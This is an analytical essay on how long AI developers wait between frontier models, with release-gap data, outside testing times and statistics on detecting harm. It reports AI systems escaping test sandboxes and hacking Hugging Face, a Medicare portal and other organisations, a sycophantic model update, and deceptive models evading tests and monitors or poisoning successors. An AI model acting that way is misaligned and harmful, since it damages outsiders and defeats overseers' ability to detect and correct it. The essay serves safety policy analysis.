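# How long to wait between frontier AI models: fixed waits, evidence gates and the pressure of competition

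## What is being observed between one frontier model and the next?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best-known families include OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) adds that the model must also differ from existing ones in scale, design or mix of abilities, because researchers understand novel models less well. A scaling step is a developer's move to a more capable model. It may be a new training run, further training of an existing model, or wider use of a new model inside the company. The observation interval is the time in which people study or use a model before its developer takes the next step.

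Developers and their critics disagree about how long to wait between frontier models and what should end the wait. A fixed wait forbids the next step until a set number of days has passed, whatever testers find in the meantime. An evidence gate forbids the next step until specified evidence of safety exists, so the wait may last a week or a year. A minimum wait plus gate combines the two. Many American states use this combination for teenage drivers, who must hold a learner's permit for six months, even if they already drive well, and then pass a road test.

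### The life of one model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The developer then fine-tunes it, often with human ratings of its answers, to make it more useful and easier to control. During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Testing starts before training ends and continues afterward. The company's own staff then use the model, a few outside customers may get limited access, the general public gets it, and eventually a newer model replaces it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups these steps into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one phase to the next.

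GPT-4 went through most of these stages on dates that are public. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model's safety document, training finished in August 2022. That month the company began recruiting outside experts, more than 50 in all, to test the model for dangers ranging from disinformation to help with chemical weapons. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet. Meanwhile OpenAI kept changing the model. *GPT-4*, the company's release announcement, reports six months of work on aligning it, which means getting it to behave as its makers wanted.

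Microsoft gave the public an early version of GPT-4 inside Bing Chat in February 2023, according to Wikipedia's *GPT-4*. OpenAI ran internal adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March and released GPT-4 under its own name four days later, as Guzman (2023) reported that day in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*. The release came between 195 and 225 days after the end of training, depending on which day in August 2022 training finished. GPT-5 did not succeed GPT-4 until 2025, when OpenAI removed the older model from ChatGPT but let software developers continue using it. Retired models may still be available for later study, since Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases, and of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists.

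That chronology omits internal deployment, which has since become the most contested stage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) drops "exclusively" and counts any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. The wider definition fits the present question better, because a model can keep shaping its successor after the public gets access.

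Stix and colleagues expect AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, for economic reasons. AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable labour, so a company that automates part of their work can pull further ahead of its rivals. Internal deployment can also start while developers are still changing the model. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff used its Claude Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development.

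### Sixty days from what, and before what?

"Wait 60 days" doesn't specify which event starts the count or which action has to wait. GPT-4's dates show how much the choice of starting event would have mattered if a 60-day rule had applied to it.

| The 60 days run from | Date for GPT-4 | The 60 days end | Effect on the release of 14 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 31 August 2022 at the latest | 30 October 2022 at the latest | None |
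| Test of the launch version | 10 March 2023 | 9 May 2023 | Eight weeks' delay |
| Public release | 14 March 2023 | 13 May 2023 | None; only a later step can wait |

Even the middle row is debatable, because OpenAI had tested several similar versions before 10 March. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, lists three possible starting points: the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint sufficiently similar to the one the company eventually deploys. The third would have made GPT-4's start earlier, by an amount that depends on what "sufficiently similar" means. annawang prefers to count from when the developer files a hash of the checkpoint with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so an outsider can later check both the date and the model.

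A dispute over Claude Mythos shows that this difficulty arises in practice. Anthropic's published safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, ties the publication of a risk discussion to deployment. According to a forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, the company had 30 days to publish after internal deployment but had to publish at once on public deployment. It published on 7 April 2026, when it announced the model. The post argues that Anthropic had probably missed the public-deployment deadline, because a small set of outside customers already had the model through a research access programme, and describes the internal deadline as unclear. Whether the company broke its own rule thus depends on whether internal release, outside customers' access or the public announcement counts as deployment.

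The action that has to wait varies just as much. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out proposals for legislation along with steps that the company was taking on its own. A Reuters report, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, lists four separate delays at the company:

- a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve future ones;
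- a postponement of the next model's pretraining from November to January;
- a later date for the full internal deployment of one frontier model;
- a recent pause in the general release of new ones.

The 14 days start when training ends, and during them researchers may use the model for safety and security work if the company has found it safe for internal use, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A company could impose any of the four delays without the others. For example, it could keep a model out of capability research for two weeks but sell it from the first day, or withhold it from customers for months while its own researchers use it daily.

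Amodei would have the law impose a longer wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model is allowed to help build the next. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, accepts the idea but wants the model to spend at least 90 days in public use first. Both proposals delay the same action, but Patel's 90 days start only at public release. If a company needed four months after training to prepare a model for release, Patel's rule would keep the model out of successor research for about seven months.

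Few of these proposals stop training itself. annawang considered a rule that would also block the training of the next checkpoint, and rejected it for two reasons. Developers would have a motive to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, because each test would delay them. Delay would also create what annawang calls an algorithmic overhang, in which improved methods accumulate unused and the next run might make a larger jump.

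### Why the steps overlap

For years, AI companies have started building their next model before they could watch how the public used the last one. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 partly as a test run for the computing system it then used to train GPT-4. The public first used GPT-3.5 on a large scale through ChatGPT, which opened in November 2022. GPT-4 had finished training that August, so whatever ChatGPT's users revealed about GPT-3.5 came too late to affect that training.

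OpenAI applied lessons from ChatGPT in its alignment work on GPT-4, which continued until March, and used data from ChatGPT and other earlier models to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts. So evidence about one model can improve the next even when their development overlaps, although it cannot inform the decision to begin a training run that has already ended.

By 2026 the overlap had grown, because models were doing part of the work of building their successors. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reported in July that Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and that the share of OpenAI's computing power that went into writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. The long-term worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable models, which then do the same. Charnock and colleagues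 describe a more immediate danger, that a misaligned or compromised model could slip exploitable weaknesses into code or poison the next model's training data. If a company waits until just before release to examine a model closely, the damage may already have passed to its successor.

A model can harm outsiders even before its release. Transformer described how two models that the public couldn't access escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. One was a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails, and the other was a more capable unreleased model.

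The release date is therefore a poor choice for the only decision point. Shevlane and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers should evaluate weaker models before a large training run, test at regular intervals during it, and be ready to delay or pause it. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments when training starts, when internal use starts, and at general release. California's SB 53 already requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, as Charnock and colleagues explain. Release still matters because it lets far more people use or misuse the model, but by then the developer may have taken the next scaling step.

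Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that while a new model is blocked, research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.) A wait therefore slows one contribution to the next model while the others continue.

### What tests can show and what only use can show

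Developers learn about a model in two ways during the interval. One is test evidence, which comes from trials that they or outside evaluators design. Its main advantage is that testers can look for a dangerous ability before anybody can exploit it, and with the safeguards removed. Much of OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, for example, concerns an early version with few safeguards, because that version showed more plainly what the model could do.

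Such testing is limited partly by who does it. OpenAI acknowledged that its experts mostly had ties to English-speaking, Western countries and tended to come from universities and industry, which influenced the risks they looked for. It also warned that their work did not comprehensively evaluate every possible risk. Time is another limit. Outside evaluators often see a model for only a small part of the interval between releases, so even several months can include very little outside observation. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* is a list that miclchen compiled from public documents with the help of an AI model, and it is better used as a guide to those documents than as a firm record. It reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, while the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude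 Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments would have taken too long to develop.

Post-deployment evidence is what people learn from a model's real use. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives four reasons why testing before deployment will miss some serious risks. First, testing tools are immature and the range of possible uses is enormous. Second, some risks arise only outside the test setting, when a model interacts with other software, other organisations or people with bad intentions. Third, a deceptive model might detect a test and behave well until it is over. Fourth, some harms take time to develop, as when the loss of jobs in a critical industry leaves it more vulnerable.

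Better tests could shrink the first problem considerably, but they can do much less about unforeseen interactions and slow harms. Deception is a difficult case because a model that can recognise a test might also hide its conduct from monitors in real use. Deployment gives the model more chances to slip up, but there is no guarantee that anyone will notice.

O'Brien and colleagues also consider what happens when a model becomes more capable after release. In one hypothetical scenario, after a long period of safe use, a company raises the hourly limit on customers' requests. Programs that let the model work through long tasks by itself used to stall after a few minutes of each hour. Now they run properly, start-ups sell them widely, and somebody uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The model's weights have not changed, and a test of the model alone under the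 old limit would probably not have revealed the danger.

What must wait therefore determines which evidence a rule can require. A gate on general release has to rely on tests, internal use and perhaps a limited release, because general release has not yet produced any results. For this reason, Shevlane and colleagues recommend widening access gradually, so that small-scale use informs the decision about larger-scale use. Internal use is real use, but employees of an AI company are unlikely to try everything the public will. A gate on the next training run, or on the use of a model in research, can also require evidence from public use, provided that customers already have the model. Patel's 90 days would supply that evidence. Anthropic's 14 days, counted from the end of training, would normally yield test results and the researchers' own experience of the model, but nothing from the general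 public.

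## How short have the intervals become?

Release dates are the only part of a model's life with a long public record. Companies rarely publish when a training run began or when their own staff started using a model. The gap between two releases therefore measures how long the public had one model before the next arrived, which can differ a good deal from how long the developer studied it. Estimates of the typical gap in 2026 range from under four days to about ten weeks, depending on who is counting and what they count.

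### How long the best model stays the best

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch defines it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

The table lists every model that beat all earlier ones on the index between March 2023 and mid-August 2026. It merges Epoch AI's separate lists for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The figures in the last two columns were calculated by subtraction, using Epoch's dates and unrounded scores.

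| Model | Developer | Release | Score | Gain on previous record | Days until next record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.2 | – | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 | 84 |
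| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 96 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 16 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 55 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 23 |
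| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | – |

GPT-4 led for almost a year. The 16 completed leads after it lasted a median of 48 days, which agrees with the "about seven weeks" Epoch AI reported in July 2026 from an earlier edition of the data.

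Nearly all of that shortening happened at once, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. The next three leads lasted 40, 34 and 38 days, already shorter than the later median. Leads lengthened to around three months in late 2024, then shortened again. Those that began in 2025 averaged 44 days, and the three completed ones from 2026 averaged 41. A trend line from GPT-4 to the present therefore falls steeply, but much less so if it starts a year later.

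Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, however small. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but the 90% uncertainty range around GPT-4's score is more than nine points wide. Epoch acknowledges that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. It also recalculates old scores as new benchmarks come in. In the July edition, GPT-5.5 Pro narrowly led Claude Fable 5, but by September the order had reversed.

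The top score then stood for about twelve weeks, until September. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's new model at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Releases came faster in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). By the 26th, Parekh's *AI* (2026) had the two companies tied at about 174.

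Eight points in about two months would be more than half a year's normal progress. Epoch's trend line projected a score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of roughly 165 to 174, so the reported score is at the upper edge of that range. However, Epoch has changed its statistical method (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so the November scores may not be comparable with September's.

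### Gaps within one company

A rule about waiting would bind a particular developer, so the gaps between one company's own models are more relevant than the gaps between changes of leader, which can involve different companies.

ARK, an investment firm with a stake in the industry's growth, calculated the gaps between releases using data from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Its medians fall steeply for OpenAI and less regularly for Anthropic. The table compares them with two other counts. The rows marked "own records" use Epoch's dates and scores up to June 2026, and include a model only if it beat all of the same company's earlier releases. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) uses a looser definition of a flagship release and averages instead of medians, with data to mid-July.

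| Days between releases | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Part of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ARK, median | 170.5 | 84.5 | 58 | 49 |
| OpenAI: own records, median | – | 85 | 61 | 49 |
| OpenAI: Segreto, average | – | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| Anthropic: ARK, median | 126 | 168 | 75 | 71.5 |
| Anthropic: own records, median | – | 124 | 75 | 56 |
| Anthropic: Segreto, average | – | 116 | 55 | 29 |

ARK's figures mostly hold up when checked, but some are medians of only two gaps, which makes them a weak starting point for a trend. The 170.5 days for OpenAI in 2023 is the midpoint between the 104 days from ChatGPT to GPT-4 and the 237 days from GPT-4 to the first GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced that November. Anthropic's 126 days is the midpoint between gaps of 119 and 133 days.

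The 168 days for Anthropic in 2024 looks wrong. It would mean that the company slowed down sharply that year, which neither of the other counts supports. One gets exactly the same figure by leaving out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and measuring straight from Claude 3 in March to the upgraded Sonnet in October. ARK may have reached it some other way, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model by Epoch's measure when it was released, so it should be counted.

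Anthropic's figure of 71.5 days for early 2026 was also soon out of date. It matches the median of two intervals, the 73 days before Claude Opus 4.6 and the 70 days before Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 followed after 42 days, and Fable 5 only 12 days after that.

With those corrections, both companies' gaps roughly halved between 2024 and the first half of 2026, to around seven or eight weeks. OpenAI's then stopped shrinking. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, 77 days after GPT-5.5, and the next two flagships, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took another 131 days in total.

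Counting releases across the whole industry gives much more dramatic figures. Segreto found that the average gap between flagship releases from seven companies fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29, then 14, then 8 in the first half of 2026. He warns against taking this at face value, because more companies had joined the race. If seven companies each release a model every 49 days, evenly spread, the public sees a new model every week, although each company still leaves seven weeks between its own. If seven more companies join at the same pace, the industry-wide gap halves even though no company is releasing models faster.

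Counting smaller models has a similar effect. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a report in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, lists 12 models from four American companies between 7 October and 18 November 2026, or one every three and a half days, but these include lightweight models for everyday tasks. Listing variants separately also inflates the number of steps in some counts. TecAdmin notes, for instance, that Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards.

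The industry-wide gap between models determines the workload of evaluators and regulators who examine every developer's models with a fixed staff. It has little to do with how long any one developer waits.

### Smaller steps, but a steeper climb

A company that releases twice as often may be taking steps half the size. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, the top score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. A gap of 49 days then carries

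14 × 49 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.9 points.

That is about a tenth of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. At the same rate, OpenAI's 85-day gap in 2024 would correspond to a gain of 3.3 points. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 each raised the top score by six points or more, but the median gain from new records since GPT-5 has been two points. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* also concludes from Epoch's chart that changes at the top now come faster but in smaller jumps.

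Progress has sped up since 2023, so the world has less time to get used to each additional point. The top score among ordinary models had risen by only 6 points a year, or one point every 61 days, whereas a point takes 26 days at the newer rate. Since late 2024 the pace has been roughly steady, and developers have been dividing the same progress into smaller releases. Shorter intervals would be fairly harmless if that were the only change.

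An earlier estimate by Epoch AI puts the turning point in April 2024, with the rate rising from 8 points a year to 15, or from one point every 46 days to one every 24. The ratio depends on where one places the turning point, but on either estimate the time per point fell by roughly half or more.

Frequent releases can make progress look faster, since a record that would have waited for the next big launch now appears earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for this by drawing straight lines between successive records and comparing progress day by day. It still found acceleration in three of the four measures it examined: Epoch's own index, a set of mathematics benchmarks, and METR's estimate of how long a task AI models can complete. The fourth, which tests coding with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch cautions that the three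 measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train hardest, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

Some evidence suggests a second acceleration, although it is harder to judge. METR investigated Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. These figures come from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi, who notes that METR's published version leaves out some key findings. Records on Epoch's index rose by about 15 points a year over METR's baseline period. If METR's multiple applied to the index, records would rise by about 4 points over a 49-day gap, with a range of 2.6 to 6.

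The public record alone does not support that conclusion. From October 2025 to June 2026 the top public score rose at about 18 points a year, so close to the baseline rate that the difference could be noise. METR's estimate also draws on models that Anthropic had not released, and thezvi concedes that without them one could argue that the pace hardly changed, apart from a jump at Claude Mythos. If METR is right, release dates have become a poorer guide to how fast developers are progressing, because more of the progress happens before release.

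OpenAI has published similar data on how well each of its own models predicts text after pretraining alone, with lower scores being better. Parekh reads from the company's chart that GPT-4 scored about 0.91 in 2023 and GPT-5.3-Codex about 0.87 in February 2026. By November GPT-6.2 Astra was at about 0.76, and an unreleased model near 0.73. So the score fell by 0.04 in almost three years and by 0.11 in the next nine months. But the measure does not capture gains from reasoning, which accounted for much of the progress in 2024 and 2025, so it exaggerates the contrast between those years and 2026.

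None of these scales measures danger. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the two models at the top of Epoch's index still fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee, so a high score can overstate what a model will do in practice. Scores can also understate a model's abilities, which is more worrying for anyone deciding how long to wait. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that new abilities appeared as his company's prediction score fell, and that nobody knew in advance when they would. A gain of two index points may mean slightly better answers to questions that models could already handle, or it may mean that a model has become useful to a hacker.

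### How long outsiders have had to test

The gap between releases limits how long the public can observe a model before its successor arrives. Outside testers work in a separate interval before release, which may have shrunk too.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3. In The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers described less thorough work with too few resources and said the company wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models to test how far they could be misused, for example for biological weapons.

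OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well. Critics also objected that OpenAI was testing intermediate checkpoints instead of the model it would release, and the company answered that the two were nearly identical.

Readers can compare this account with what companies and evaluators have written in the documents miclchen collected. Red-teamers attack a model on purpose to find its faults.

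| Model | Release | Outside testers | Documented time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | Recruited experts | Recruiting began about 7 months before; access time not stated |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months, inferred from dates |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | About a week |
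| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work within four weeks of access |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
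| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

The two figures in "six months to days" are not fully comparable. The six months for GPT-4 covers a whole testing programme, and nobody has published how long any single expert had the model. The days for o3 are the time individual testers had, and METR had at least 15 days. Still, red-teamers worked on GPT-4o for months before its release, and no later entry comes close. The Financial Times was probably right that testing time fell, even if its two figures exaggerate the drop.

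The drop also seems to have come early. METR had 6 to 12 days with the o1 models in September 2024, a week with GPT-4.5, about three weeks with GPT-5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute's time with Claude models shrank from about a week to three working days, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Companies also choose whether to disclose these durations, so the unreported ones could be longer or shorter.

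OpenAI is partly right about automation. A company can rerun an existing test on a new model in hours, and if the model is only two index points better than the last one, most of the old tests will still be informative. Automation helps less when evaluators need a new kind of experiment, as Apollo Research did for Opus 4.6. Outsiders will find the defence of checkpoints harder to evaluate, since only the company can see how much it changed the model afterwards.

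The UK institute had Opus 4.6 for three working days during the 73 days between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight of the 49 days between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. That is about four weeks, or more than half of a 49-day gap. Among the models in the table with a stated access time, only GPT-5 met that minimum.

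## How quickly does evidence of harm accumulate after a release?

At the pace of early 2026, a developer has about seven weeks to collect evidence from public use of one model before it releases the next. Seven weeks without a report of serious harm is strong evidence against faults that would affect many users. It is much weaker evidence against rare faults, and weaker still if the harm usually takes months to come to light.

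### What a quiet interval rules out

If a harm has not occurred in n independent exposures, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. An exposure is any occasion on which the harm could have occurred, such as a conversation with a chatbot or an hour's work by an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser).

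The rule follows from a short calculation. If each exposure has a probability p of causing harm, the chance that all n pass safely is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. The highest rate that still fits the silence, at the 95% level, is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

A thousand harmless conversations therefore rule out a fault that appears more often than about once in 333 conversations, but a fault that appears once in 1,000 would still have a 37% chance of not appearing in any of them.

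Common faults appear almost immediately in a popular product. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries a day. Even at one billion a day, a fault that affected one answer in a million would have a 95% chance of appearing within the first three million answers, which would take less than five minutes. Users also recognise many common faults without help. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic: it flattered people and endorsed whatever they said. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

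The calculation depends on counting exposures correctly. A million conversations might come from 20,000 people who had 50 each, with each person mostly making the same kind of request. It is then safer to count people, which raises the bound from one in 333,000 conversations to about one in 6,700 people.

The exposures must also be relevant to the harm. Millions of conversations about recipes provide no evidence on whether an agent will break into a computer network. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. If there was one such run per organisation, the rate was one in 47,000, and a tester who made 1,000 similar runs would have had a 2% chance of seeing any hacking. But perhaps only a small fraction of the runs gave Claude any route to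 an outside organisation. The rate among those runs would be much higher, and it is the relevant rate for an agent with internet access.

For the gravest harms, people care more about the total number of events than the rate per conversation. A larger user base doesn't help to bound that total, because the tighter bound on each conversation is cancelled out by the greater number of conversations. T days without an event rule out only an average of more than three events per T days. Seven weeks without an event are therefore compatible with an average of one every 16 days, or 22 over the following year if use stays the same. Being 95% confident of less than one event a year would take three years without an event, far longer than any developer leaves between models.

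### Harm that nobody has noticed yet

All this assumes that people learn of each harmful event as soon as it happens. In practice there is a detection lag, the time between the event and when someone able to act on it knows of it and its cause. If the lag is long, a developer may decide on the next model before anyone has found existing evidence against the current one.

A simple model gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose that harmful events occur evenly over T days, and that the lag follows an exponential distribution with an average of m days. "Exponential" here means that an event which nobody has found yet has the same chance of discovery each day, however old it is. An event on day t has T − t days in which to surface, and does so with probability 1 − e^(−(T − t)/m). Averaging over the whole interval gives the share of events that someone has noticed by day T:

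share noticed = 1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m)).

An interval can appear free of events because nobody has noticed them yet. The upper bound from the rule of three, 3/n, therefore has to be divided by the share of events that are noticed, which gives 3/(n × share). The table applies this correction for an average lag of 60 days, an assumption chosen for illustration. The last two columns give the highest yearly number of events that cannot be ruled out at the 95% level after an interval in which none were noticed.

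| Quiet interval | Events noticed by its end | The 3/n bound grows by a factor of | Events per year not ruled out, with instant detection | Events per year not ruled out, with a 60-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 11% | 9.3 | 78 | 720 |
| 49 days | 32% | 3.2 | 22 | 71 |
| 90 days | 48% | 2.1 | 12 | 25 |
| 180 days | 68% | 1.5 | 6 | 9 |

With a 60-day lag, 14 days without recorded harm are very weak evidence that a model is safe. A model that caused an average of two harmful events a day would still have about a 5% chance of showing none in the records after its first 14 days.

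Extra days help most when the interval is short. If the interval T is much smaller than m, the share of events noticed is roughly T/(2m). Doubling the interval then doubles both the number of events and the share noticed, which cuts the bound on the yearly rate to about a quarter. Making the interval three and a half times as long, from 14 days to 49, cuts the bound to a tenth. Doubling it from 90 days to 180 cuts the bound to a little more than a third.

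The results depend heavily on the assumed lag. After seven weeks, people would have noticed 80% of events if the average lag were ten days and 18% if it were 120 days.

### How long recent incidents took to surface

A few incidents have public dates that can serve as a rough check on the 60 days. "Discovery" in the table means the developer or its tester knew what had happened and which model had caused it.

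| Incident | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Days from event to discovery | Where it arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: sycophantic GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025 | By 28 April | 29 April | 3 or fewer | Public use |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9–13 July 2026 | By 21 July | 21 July | 8 to 12 at most | Internal testing |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | Mid-August | To the agency 10 September, to the public 23 September | About 58 | Internal testing |
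| Google: three companies | May 2026 | Late July | 18 September | About 50 to 90 | Outside testing |
| Anthropic: three organisations | – | Late July | 30 July | – | Outside testing |

The Hugging Face case shows why the definition of the lag includes knowing the cause. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and described it publicly in mid-July. According to Antena 3's *Politico*, a Romanian summary of Politico's reporting, it was still unclear which models were behind the attack or whether a person had directed them. James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relayed a report that OpenAI took ten days to provide the answer. For about a week, the victim knew of the harm but nobody could have attributed it to a particular model.

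One could also measure the lag from an earlier date. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces related behaviour by its agents back to May. If nobody at the company grasped its importance until July, the lag was between 51 and 81 days.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI, the Australian agency that runs the portal and the public learned of the event at different times. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, about 58 days after the event, and took nearly four more weeks to email the agency. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post compiled from press reports and OpenAI's own statement, the agency read the email a day later, told the national cyber authority on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* describes how the prime minister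 made the case public in New York the following day. OpenAI therefore learned of the event after two months, the agency after almost three, and the public after 97 days. OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish investigating first, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. A rule that relied on a regulator's knowledge would have had to allow for a longer lag than one that relied on the company's.

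Google's case came to light through Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking abilities for several developers. Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) places the events in May and quotes Irregular as saying it notified all the affected developers in late July. In The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Irregular confirms that the breaches at Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that arose in its tests were all part of the same issue. KTVU gives the date Anthropic disclosed its three cases but not when they happened, so those cases don't help estimate the lag.

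A lag of 60 days is about right for the Medicare and Google cases but much too long for the other two. The four known lags average about 35 days, using the middle of each range. Even with a 35-day lag, people would have noticed only 18% of harmful events after two weeks and 46% after seven.

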